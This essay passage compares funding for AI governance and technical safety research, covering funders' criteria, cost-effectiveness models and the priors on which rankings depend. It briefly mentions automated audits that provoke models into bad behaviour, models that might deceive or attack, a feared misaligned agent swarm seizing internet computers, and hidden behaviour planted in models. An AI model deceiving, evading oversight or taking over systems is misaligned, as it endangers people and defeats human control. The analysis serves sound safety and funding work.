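Most funders don't publish anything as detailed as SFF's results. In June 2025, when CAIP had run out of money, Green-Lowe argued that the major AI safety funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. He named Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

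Green-Lowe had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Applicants knew in advance how judges would score them. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He wanted AI funders to publish similar scoring rules, but would let them overrule a score if they explained why.

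His main evidence was the letters CAIP received, none of which contained a score. Open Philanthropy wrote that CAIP's counterfactual impact did not meet its "especially high bar" for this type of advocacy organisation, and that it doubted the group's political skills. It did not say how it had measured either. One SFF recommender admitted they had little inside knowledge of Washington and mostly deferred to people who did.

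Green-Lowe acknowledged that the funders have some criteria. Open Philanthropy's published considerations for governance grants include an applicant's theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, but its staff weigh them "holistically". LTFF's managers have scored applications from −5 to +5 and set a minimum average for funding. Longview includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant to donors. None of the funders told CAIP how its application compared with others on any stated scale.

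Green-Lowe sent all five funders a draft. Some corrected factual errors, but he thought none of the corrections changed his main point. One LTFF manager told him that no functional fund has formal grantmaking criteria and that LTFF deliberately includes people with different principles. Green-Lowe responded with examples of foundations that publish scoring rules. Another LTFF manager had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. By 2025 he had concluded that reliable cost-effectiveness estimates were so hard to make that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment.

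A third grantmaker worried that applicants would aim for the score instead of the goal. For example, if a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, a group could arrange many useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings. In a separate exchange, a commenter said that people can track advocacy's progress in much more detail than Green-Lowe had implied, and Green-Lowe agreed that he had put the point too loosely. He has suggested measures such as counting edits to bills and endorsements in congressional press releases.

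Similar replies apply to Longview's private grants. In response to *An Opinionated Review*, a Longview grantmaker agreed that there was little public evidence that Longview's work was useful, and offered more information to people seriously considering gifts of over $100,000 and to their close advisers. This may help a large donor, but outsiders still cannot check Longview's judgment that advocacy is underfunded.

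Green-Lowe is right that written criteria would make decisions easier to compare and criticise. But the criteria would not remove the main disagreement between governance and technical safety, because someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose a technical group scores 8 out of 10 for track record and 4 for its route to changing developers' behaviour, while a governance group scores 4 and 8. The technical group wins by 6.4 to 5.6 if track record counts for 60% of the total, and loses by the same margin if it counts for 40%.

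He also argues that if funders cannot estimate a grant's effect even to the nearest factor of ten, they should prioritize every plausible grant in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. But choosing the best category requires the same kind of estimate. A technical researcher could accept his premise and propose funding every plausible alignment project instead.

For donors who distrust the large funders, Green-Lowe suggests hiring an analyst to write criteria and run one grant round for about $50,000. If better choices make each dollar *m* times as useful, hiring the analyst pays off when the total budget is above *$50,000 × m/(m − 1)*. A donor who expects to double the value of each grant would break even at $100,000, as Green-Lowe proposes. A donor who expects only a 10% improvement would need at least $550,000.

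### Why allocations say little about returns

US tax law discourages donations for lobbying, regardless of how much good they do. Charities that can offer donors a tax deduction may do only limited lobbying. Under one common test, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. Organisations like CAIP can lobby more freely, but their donors get no deduction. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents per dollar, a donor willing to give up $1 million after tax can give about $1.54 million to a charity but only $1 million to a lobbying group. The lobbying group would have to do 54% more good with each dollar it received to match the charity. In a letter to CAIP, Open Philanthropy mentioned less favourable tax treatment as one reason that money for such groups is scarce.

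Political exposure can also keep a funder from supporting work its staff think useful. Smith notes that Coefficient Giving has become a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated, and a controversial campaign could give them more to attack. *An Opinionated Review* claims that Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Open Philanthropy, ruled out governance groups willing to work with the political right. The review does not document the claim, but accepts that a donor may not want to fund work he would have to defend. It suggests publishing a list of grants that staff favour but the donor will not make. This would help other donors tell grants that staff had judged poor from those the donor had declined for political reasons.

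Grantmakers may also prefer work they understand. Green-Lowe estimated that AI safety funders employed about four grantmakers with a research background for every one with a background in political advocacy, and argued that this favours research. That could explain some decisions, although respondents' professional backgrounds made little difference to their answers in Scott Alexander's survey. Watney's appointment is a partial test of this explanation. If Coefficient Giving funds many more advocacy groups under him without a corresponding improvement in the applicants, it may have funded few before because of who was making the decisions.

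A funder can spend more on technical safety than on governance because technical work costs more, even if it expects both to do equal good. Coefficient Giving encourages some technical grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries. Suppose a funder wants to add 20 technical researchers and 20 policy specialists and thinks both groups would do equal good. If each researcher costs $600,000 a year, including computing, and each specialist costs $200,000, technical safety receives $12 million, or 75% of the money, and governance receives $4 million.

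A field can also receive little money because few organisations are ready to use it. Suppose a funder has $100 million and believes advocacy does three times as much good per dollar as technical research, but existing advocacy groups can use only $10 million. The funder would give the other $90 million to technical research, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that it thinks advocacy is less effective. The next dollar should still go to technical research, unless the funder can help start more advocacy groups. Coefficient Giving has begun looking for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations through Project Tailwind, and Watney is recruiting policy entrepreneurs. If they succeed, the best use of the next dollar could change even if no existing group becomes more effective.

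## Calculating a return from stated assumptions

A cost-effectiveness estimate tries to quantify how much a grant lowers risk, which SFF's curves cannot do. Its author breaks the route from a grant to lower risk into steps, gives each step a probability, multiplies the probabilities and divides the result by the cost.

### A rough sum for GovAI

Sempere tried this kind of calculation on GovAI after his experiment with the nine grants. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere 2022) considers one way GovAI could have an effect, which is by influencing the company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

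| Step | Sempere's number |
|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% |
| Chance that it goes well without GovAI | 50% |
| Chance that it goes well with GovAI | 55% |

GovAI raises the last step from 50% to 55%, a gain of five percentage points, so the reduction in risk should be 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.162%. Sempere reports 0.081%, exactly half, probably because he also multiplied by the 50% in the fourth row. That would be a mistake, because it cuts the five-point gain to 2.5 points. He writes only that he used a calculator, and the source files of his posts, in a repository update called *feat*, link to no model for this calculation, so the only evidence for this explanation is the arithmetic.

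Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported a reduction of 0.52%. The ranges he printed give a mean of about 0.052%, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. A later paragraph uses 0.72%, which matches neither figure. The median from the printed ranges is only about 0.011%, lower than the mean because a few very favourable combinations of inputs pull the mean up.

The last input matters as much as any of these slips. Sempere chose five points mostly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere called this method "very crude" and could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from under 0.5 points to over 5. Lowering the input from 5 points to 0.5, with the other steps unchanged, changes the resulting reduction from 0.162% to 0.016%.

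The estimate also covers only one route to impact. A commenter thought it was too optimistic, and also objected that it left out field-building, which he considered GovAI's main contribution. Sempere accepted in a later post that other routes might be more important. The estimate could therefore be too high for the route it covers and too low for GovAI as a whole.

The calculation does not include a cost. Sempere cited another writer's estimate that donors should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01% of existential risk removed. If GovAI's work removed 0.72%, it would be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At the corrected figure of 0.052%, it would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, probably still far more than GovAI had spent. His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity therefore still holds after the correction, if the inputs are roughly right. But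 a technical group might pass the same test, and the calculation does not estimate the marginal return.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that a probability carries no authority by itself and may be only a guess, although people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement. This is a good reason not to rely on Sempere's total. He defends the method on the grounds that explicit steps are easier to challenge. A reader can find a mistaken factor of two in his calculation, but not in a grantmaker's general impression.

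### Models of field-building

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety commissioned more detailed models that measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. Other work counts for more or less according to the type of researcher, their ability and how relevant the subject is to safety. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs expected with it minus the number expected without it.

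| Programme | Cost | Extra QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden behaviour planted in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| A talented research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
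| Atlas Fellowship, for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

By these figures, the social was about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring the scientist. The social cost about $15 per participant, and the modellers assumed that attending would shift people's research very slightly towards more relevant subjects for years afterwards. They also counted a professor as ten scientists. Organisers can check costs and attendance, but the size of the shift and the weights are judgements. The modellers did not conclude that the Center should run only socials, partly because socials are hard to expand.

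The comparison between students and professionals also depends heavily on how the value of research changes over time. The models treat research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so a year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate. For someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, a year of research now is worth only 0.23 years of research done then. A future researcher is therefore worth about 26 times as much under the second assumption as under the first.

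*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in QARYs, which count only contributions to technical research and exclude work by politicians or lobbyists. A fellowship that trained only legislative staff would score zero, even if those staff went on to write many good laws. The modellers suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but a funder would then have to rely on the kind of opinion surveys described earlier.

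### Models of research, delay and compute

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimated that one additional researcher is worth the equivalent of a few million dollars in donations a year. The calculation attributed a 0.75% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Correcting this figure alone would raise the result 33-fold in any model that multiplies by it. Hazem left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of AI-sceptical assumptions.

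*The impact you might have working on AI safety* treats the problem as a simple race between progress on alignment and the arrival of dangerous AI. Finishing the safety work a month earlier helps only if the dangerous system would have arrived during that month. If the chance of that is 2%, finishing a month earlier raises the chance that safety work wins the race by two percentage points. Governance work that delays the dangerous system by a month helps just as much. The author calls the assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and does not know whether better ones would raise or lower the result.

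*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives governance a much larger role. In its model, one developer divides its computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. A regulator chooses the division that minimises the chance of losing control of AI, while limiting delays and the services that customers lose. In the main case, customers lose about two months' worth of services.

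The best rule that takes computing power for safety only from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The underlying hazard falls by roughly half in both cases, but the chance of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. A funder who measures success in percentage points would therefore value the policy more than twice as much if they assumed the higher starting risk.

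The starting risks are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that half of ordinary progress in safety needs no dedicated computing and that the other half has diminishing returns. Tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% would then speed up learning by only about 37%. Some inputs have a firmer basis, such as the growth rate, which matches Anthropic's spending on computing. That spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

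The model assumes that a regulator can already see how the developer uses its computers and enforce the division, which is what a governance campaign would have to achieve. Its cost measure includes the services customers lose, but not what advocates and governments would spend to create such a regulator. The 24 points are also a joint result of the rule and the research.

### A two-part model

A model with two variables can illustrate how methods and rules depend on each other, though its values are not estimates. Let *q* be the chance that adequate safety methods exist in time, and let *a* be the chance that developers use them if they exist. If a good outcome requires both, its chance is *q × a*. Raising *q* by one percentage point adds *a* points to the chance of success, and raising *a* by one point adds *q* points.

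| Case | *q* | *a* | Chance of success | Gain from one point of *q* | Gain from one point of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods are hard to find, but developers are willing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Methods are easy to find, but developers are reluctant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

A technical gain counts four times as much as an equal gain in adoption in the first case, and a quarter as much in the second. Both cases have the same chance of success, so two funders could agree on the total risk and still disagree by a factor of 16 about the value of technical gains relative to adoption gains.

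A footnote in *feat* suggests that when kinds of work depend on each other in this way and coordination is imperfect, aiming for the right proportion of people in each area may work better than repeatedly estimating marginal values.

Governance determines only part of *a*, because developers also have commercial reasons to use safety methods. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit. A minimum safety standard increases investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The paper gives a reason to think rules can raise *a*, but it considers only lesser errors, such as bad advice to a customer, and provides no number for catastrophic risks.

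Governance might also succeed without adequate methods, by halting dangerous development. Let *h* be the chance of such a halt. If developers would use any adequate method, and either adequate methods or a halt would be enough, the chance of success is *1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)*. Raising *h* by one percentage point raises the chance of success by *1 − q* percentage points, because a halt changes the outcome only if adequate methods do not exist.

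Pessimism about technical research therefore lowers the value of governance work in one version and raises it in the other. Suppose a funder lowers *q* from 0.2 to 0.05. If both methods and adoption are necessary, the value of a point of adoption falls from 0.2 to 0.05 points, because there will probably be nothing worth adopting. If a halt can succeed alone, the value of a point of *h* rises from 0.8 to 0.95 points. "Governance" covers both kinds of work, so a funder has to know which kind a grant supports before applying either formula.

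A more complete version includes both kinds. The chance of success is *h + (1 − h)qa*, which is 24.4% when *q* is 0.2, *a* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.1. Raising *h* by one percentage point adds 0.84 points to that chance, compared with 0.72 for *q* and 0.18 for *a*. On these numbers, work towards a halt is worth slightly more per point than technical research, and work on adoption is worth much less than either.

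All of these formulas treat the three chances as independent, which they probably are not. A cheaper safety method is more likely to be ready in time, and companies are easier to persuade to use it. Under the simple *q × a* model, a technical grant that raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.21 and *a* from 0.8 to 0.82 would increase the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if it raised only *q*. Evidence that alignment is very hard could lower *q* but make governments more willing to order a halt.

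### What a point costs

To compare grants, a funder also needs to know the cost of raising *q*, *a* or *h* by a point. If a point of *q* costs *c_q* and a point of *a* costs *c_a*, the return per dollar in the simple model is *a/c_q* for technical work and *q/c_a* for work on adoption. With *q* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.8, technical work returns more per dollar unless a point of *q* costs at least four times as much as a point of *a*.

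Economists have estimated how much it is worth spending to reduce AI's existential risk, but not the relative returns to governance and technical safety funding. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk would occur within two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the low end of expert estimates of its probability.

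These figures estimate the value of lower risk but not the cost of achieving it. At $100,000 per person, reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth $34 trillion to about 340 million Americans. Almost any plausible grant would be worth its cost by that measure, so it cannot help a funder choose between two such grants.

The cost of a point of *q* depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. Users of an older calculator, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, estimate the total risk and how large the safety research community will be by the time dangerous systems exist. The size matters because an extra person usually adds less to a large field than to a small one.

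One simple way to model unknown difficulty is to assume that the work required is equally likely to fall within any doubling across a wide range. Suppose the problem needs between 1,000 and about 1 million researcher-years, a range of ten doublings. Each doubling of effort then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If the field will complete 4,000 researcher-years in time, about what 600 people would do in seven years, that is two doublings from 1,000, so the chance of success, *q*, is 0.2. Adding one percentage point requires 7.2% more work, or 287 researcher-years. At $500,000 per researcher-year, the figure used in the Center for AI Safety's models, that costs about $144 million.

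If solving the problem instead takes between 25,000 and about 26 million researcher-years, and the field will complete 100,000, then *q* is again 0.2, but raising it by one percentage point costs $3.6 billion. Two people who agree that technical research has a 20% chance of success could therefore disagree 25-fold about the cost of improving that chance.

Published calculations are less useful for policy campaigns. A reader of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* asked how governance and advocacy would fit in, and considered doing a rough calculation for an international treaty to pause AI development. In a discussion of influential institutions, someone asked whether a model implied that spending $1 billion on improving the US president's office would cut existential risk by about 0.0135 percentage points. One of the model's creators replied that people should put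 very little trust in its absolute numbers.

The cost of a point of *a* can still be calculated. If a campaign costs *C*, raises the chance of a law by *p*, and the law would raise *a* by *d* points, each expected point costs *C/(p × d)*. If the invented $4 million campaign from the California example raises the chance of a law by 10 percentage points, and the law would raise *a* by 5 points, each expected point costs $8 million. If the law mostly restates what companies already do and would raise *a* by only 0.1 points, each expected point costs $400 million.

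A law could also do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says the funder was often unsure whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad in the long run, and that this doubt often stopped it from prioritising the goal. If the law has a 70% chance of raising *a* by 5 points and a 30% chance of lowering it by 5, the expected gain is 2 points and the cost per point rises from $8 million to $20 million. Technical research can also do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, as critics say RLHF did.

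The table applies the *q × a* model to these invented costs. It keeps *q* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.8 throughout, and leaves out the chance of harm. The last column gives the added chance of success in millionths, the same scale as the "micro-dooms" that one LTFF manager proposed.

| Grant | Cost of one point of *q* or *a* | Added chance of success per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research, easier problem | $144 million | 56 in a million |
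| Technical research, harder problem | $3.6 billion | 2 in a million |
| Campaign for a law that changes conduct | $8 million | 250 in a million |
| Campaign for a law that changes little | $400 million | 5 in a million |

The campaign is either over 100 times better than technical research or 11 times worse, depending on which rows the funder believes. These ratios apply only to a small extra grant, because a funder could not get the same law passed more than once.

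A funder can make the calculation more useful by finding where the ranking changes. The $4 million campaign is the better grant if the law would raise *a* by more than about 1.1 points in the easier version of the technical problem, or about 0.05 points in the harder version. Evidence can help a funder judge whether a law would pass the first threshold, for example by showing whether developers covered by SB 53 start to do safety work they had not already promised. It helps much less in choosing between the two versions of the technical problem, because no one will know how much work alignment requires until someone has solved it.

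## Why prior beliefs decide the answer

In the last calculation, a hypothetical law campaign beat technical research by a factor of over 100 or lost to it by a factor of 11, depending on numbers that no grant record contains. Funders have to estimate those numbers from their priors, which are the beliefs about what reduces AI risk that they held before seeing the evidence. Responses to Scott Alexander's survey suggest how much priors matter, since people who rated one policy option highly tended to rate the others highly too. The ranking depends most on five priors, which concern how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI arrives, whether developers adopt safety methods without pressure, whether governments can act well in time, and whether either kind of work does harm.

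### How hard alignment is

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that alignment is very hard. They work on governance at MIRI, which once specialised in technical research. They think developers are on track to build AI that far surpasses people, with little understanding of how it works and no robust way to steer it, and that learning enough to proceed safely could take decades.

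Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, holds nearly the opposite view. He calls the alignment of current models "basically solved" on his page at MATS, a training programme. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports two of his reasons. He thinks models pick up a fairly good understanding of human values from their training text. He also thinks developers can fail many times and correct their mistakes, because no single new model will be so far ahead that one failure is final.

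Opposite beliefs about alignment can both lower the ranking of technical research. MIRI moved away from alignment research because the problem looked too hard to solve in time. Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Both then became interested in governance or the tools for it. Garriga-Alonso now favours technology that helps rivals cooperate, such as ways to verify what a data centre is running, though he still wants research on aligning future models. Technical research is worth most to people between these two positions, who think researchers can solve the problem but have not yet done so.

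Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is one of them. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) relies on automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into bad behaviour and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Optimists cite this as evidence that alignment is tractable. Leike does too, but he adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. The audits can't show how hard it will be to oversee systems smarter than people, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood also see as the real difficulty, according to Transformer.

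### MIRI's change of course

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation that moved its own money and staff from technical work to governance. By December 2020 it was describing the research push it had begun in 2017 as having "largely failed". It changed its strategy during 2023 and announced the change in early 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to staff becoming more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

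MIRI (2024) lists the evidence behind both changes in its strategy update. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, which suggested that researchers had less time. The public and policymakers also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. The majority leader opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking participants to estimate the chance of a doomsday scenario.

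MIRI wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) calls for the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI believes that nothing less will prevent disaster.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and for the next one to three years she expected more from persuading developers' decision-makers than from regulation. A commenter objected for a different reason, arguing that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea,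 and then made sudden progress. If the commenter is right, slow progress so far is weak evidence about the next ten years, and a donor should fund more people with unusual approaches.

Another commenter, defending MIRI's approach, conceded that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention.

MIRI's budget shows the turn. MIRI (2025) projected about $8 million in spending for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which covers most of its governance work. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

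### AI that does alignment research

MIRI's pessimism depended on alignment research continuing at roughly its old speed. Leike thinks it can go faster. He wants a model that is as good as people at alignment research and aligned enough for them to trust it with the job. That is a much easier target than aligning a superintelligence directly, and he considers it "in sight". By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of its transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

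Anthropic's later study of automated researchers supports Leike's view for problems with ready-made tests. But he admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on research without clear measures of success, and he doesn't know why.

A reader of his post argued that research groups can correct each other because they make different mistakes, while copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Better models might not fix this problem. By the formula used earlier for survey respondents, 1,000 copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would count as only about two independent researchers.

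Someone who shares Leike's view should expect technical grants to buy far more research than they used to, and Resolution justifies its $160 million the same way. Someone persuaded by the reader's objection might pay for people to check the agents' work, or for policies that give those people time to check it.

### How soon powerful AI arrives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks time is short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

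Garriga-Alonso expects smoother progress. He argues that new models need too much capital, and improve too slowly during training, for any one of them to leap ahead. Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive can also differ widely, even among close colleagues. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median was nine years, but one researcher expected 52.

Both sides cite AI's growing share of the research done at AI developers. Amodei treats it as the start of a dangerous acceleration. Leike agrees that the process has begun and may leave little time, but he sees it as a continuous series of small improvements that lets developers adjust their safeguards as they go.

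Slow work is less useful in both fields if dangerous AI arrives soon. A legislative campaign that took 23 months, as California's did, would leave one month for the law to have any effect if dangerous AI were 24 months away, and 97 months if it were ten years away. A funder with short timelines might therefore prefer company commitments and automated research to legislation and basic theory.

### Buying time for technical work

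Amodei argues in his September essay for slowing AI down so that technical work can finish. He says he wrote it because of the acceleration and the Hugging Face attack, and he proposes three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
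3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently. Studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

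On this view, governance that buys time becomes more valuable as technical research becomes more productive. In the two-part model, by contrast, a halt mattered most when research was likely to fail. Suppose dangerous AI is 12 months away. A two-month delay changes the outcome only if the remaining alignment work takes between 12 and 14 months, and a two-year delay only if it takes between 12 and 36 months. Neither delay is long enough for someone who thinks the work needs ten years, or necessary for someone who thinks it needs six months.

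Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei on this point in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the research. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Both men want governments to slow AI down, but a donor who shares Amodei's view could be satisfied with domestic rules, while one who shares Lifland's would also fund work on a deal with China.

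The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, objects to both. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix particular faults as they find them. If he is right, researchers can learn little about future systems before those systems exist, and most of the time gained by delaying them would be wasted.

### Whether developers adopt safety methods unprompted

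In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) makes the best-known case that Anthropic's safety practices influence other companies. He calls this process a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice.

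Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't produce it without regulation. According to Transformer, he says they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to a level people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so a race towards them would not be enough.

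Both sides can cite Anthropic's agreement to try a 14-day waiting period, during which it would not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is acting before any law requires it to, but its chief executive, Amodei, proposes a much longer legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He stresses that the figures for the longer period are very uncertain.

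In the two-part model, people who trust developers would value technical work more, because they expect companies to use what researchers find. They would also expect less from advocacy, because it has less room to increase adoption. But Amodei himself wants legislation, so believing in voluntary adoption does not commit anyone to funding only technical work.

### Whether governments can act well in time

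MIRI's Barnett and Scher name the political and technical feasibility of a halt as their most important assumptions. They propose building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development later. This could appeal even to someone who doubts that governments would act today, since it keeps the option open. Greenblatt has estimated that political will for international coordination, together with serious investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

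The sceptical case is mostly that political institutions move slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants developers to set standards together in the meantime, because laws take time. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Governments may also act badly. Lifland supports letting them block dangerous models, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid them.

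The official reaction to Amodei's September essay gave each side something to cite. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen. In November, Amodei pointed to a White House accord that advocated steps similar to the first step he had proposed, and to a new channel for reporting AI incidents to China. Neither slows AI down, but both could make a later agreement easier.

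A funder who expects governments to be too slow will tend to favour work with developers and technical research. One who expects governments to act soon but clumsily has a reason to favour policy research over advocacy, since the main problem would be the content of the rules.

### Whether the work does harm

Safety work at a leading developer could make things worse by speeding up the whole field. Decker goes further and claims that alignment research "is simply capabilities research". If so, every technical grant would also pay for faster AI. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but says it also gives Anthropic more power to pull other companies towards safer practice.

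Governance work can backfire too. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander guesses that removing any one company from the race would slow AI by less than 10%, and might even speed it up, because the company's researchers and chips would move to the remaining companies. He prefers a coordinated slowdown. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update argued that if MIRI built its public case on alignment being hard, and researchers then made apparent progress, MIRI could lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else.

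Both sides cite Anthropic's record when they argue about whether technical work does harm. Amodei says this record validates the company's strategy, because Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz says the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that its example also draws others into racing.

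Beliefs about harm can greatly affect the value of a grant. In the earlier example of a law that might backfire, a 30% chance of harm cut the expected gain from 5 points to 2. A funder who put that chance at 50% would expect no gain.

### What Bayes' rule says about new evidence

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)*

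*H* is the claim, *E* is the evidence, and *P(E | H)* is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, and when it is close to 1, the evidence barely changes the odds.

In a hypothetical example, a believer in governance gives an 80% probability to the claim that AI laws change what developers do, and a sceptic gives it 20%. A legislature then passes a new AI law. Both people think the chance of this was 60% if laws change developers' conduct and 50% if they don't, since politicians can pass an ineffective law almost as easily as an effective one. The new law was therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the believer's probability from 80% to about 83% and the sceptic's from 20% to about 23%.

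| What happens | Chance if laws change conduct | Chance if they do not | Believer, from 80% | Sceptic, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI law passes | 60% | 50% | 83% | 23% |
| A covered developer starts tests it had refused to run | 50% | 10% | 95% | 56% |
| A year passes and it has not started them | 50% | 90% | 69% | 12% |

After the law passes, the believer and the sceptic are still about 60 percentage points apart. It would take eight such laws to raise the sceptic's confidence above 50%, and only if each were independent evidence. A law copied from another state would not count as independent. A single change in a developer's conduct would be stronger evidence, although the two would still disagree about how confident to be.

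People who apply the rule may also reach different conclusions because they disagree about the likelihood ratio. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning of catastrophe. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares most of the alarming incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags. If developers learn of failures mainly by switching safeguards off, such failures are likely whether or not the finished product is safe, so the ratio is close to 1.

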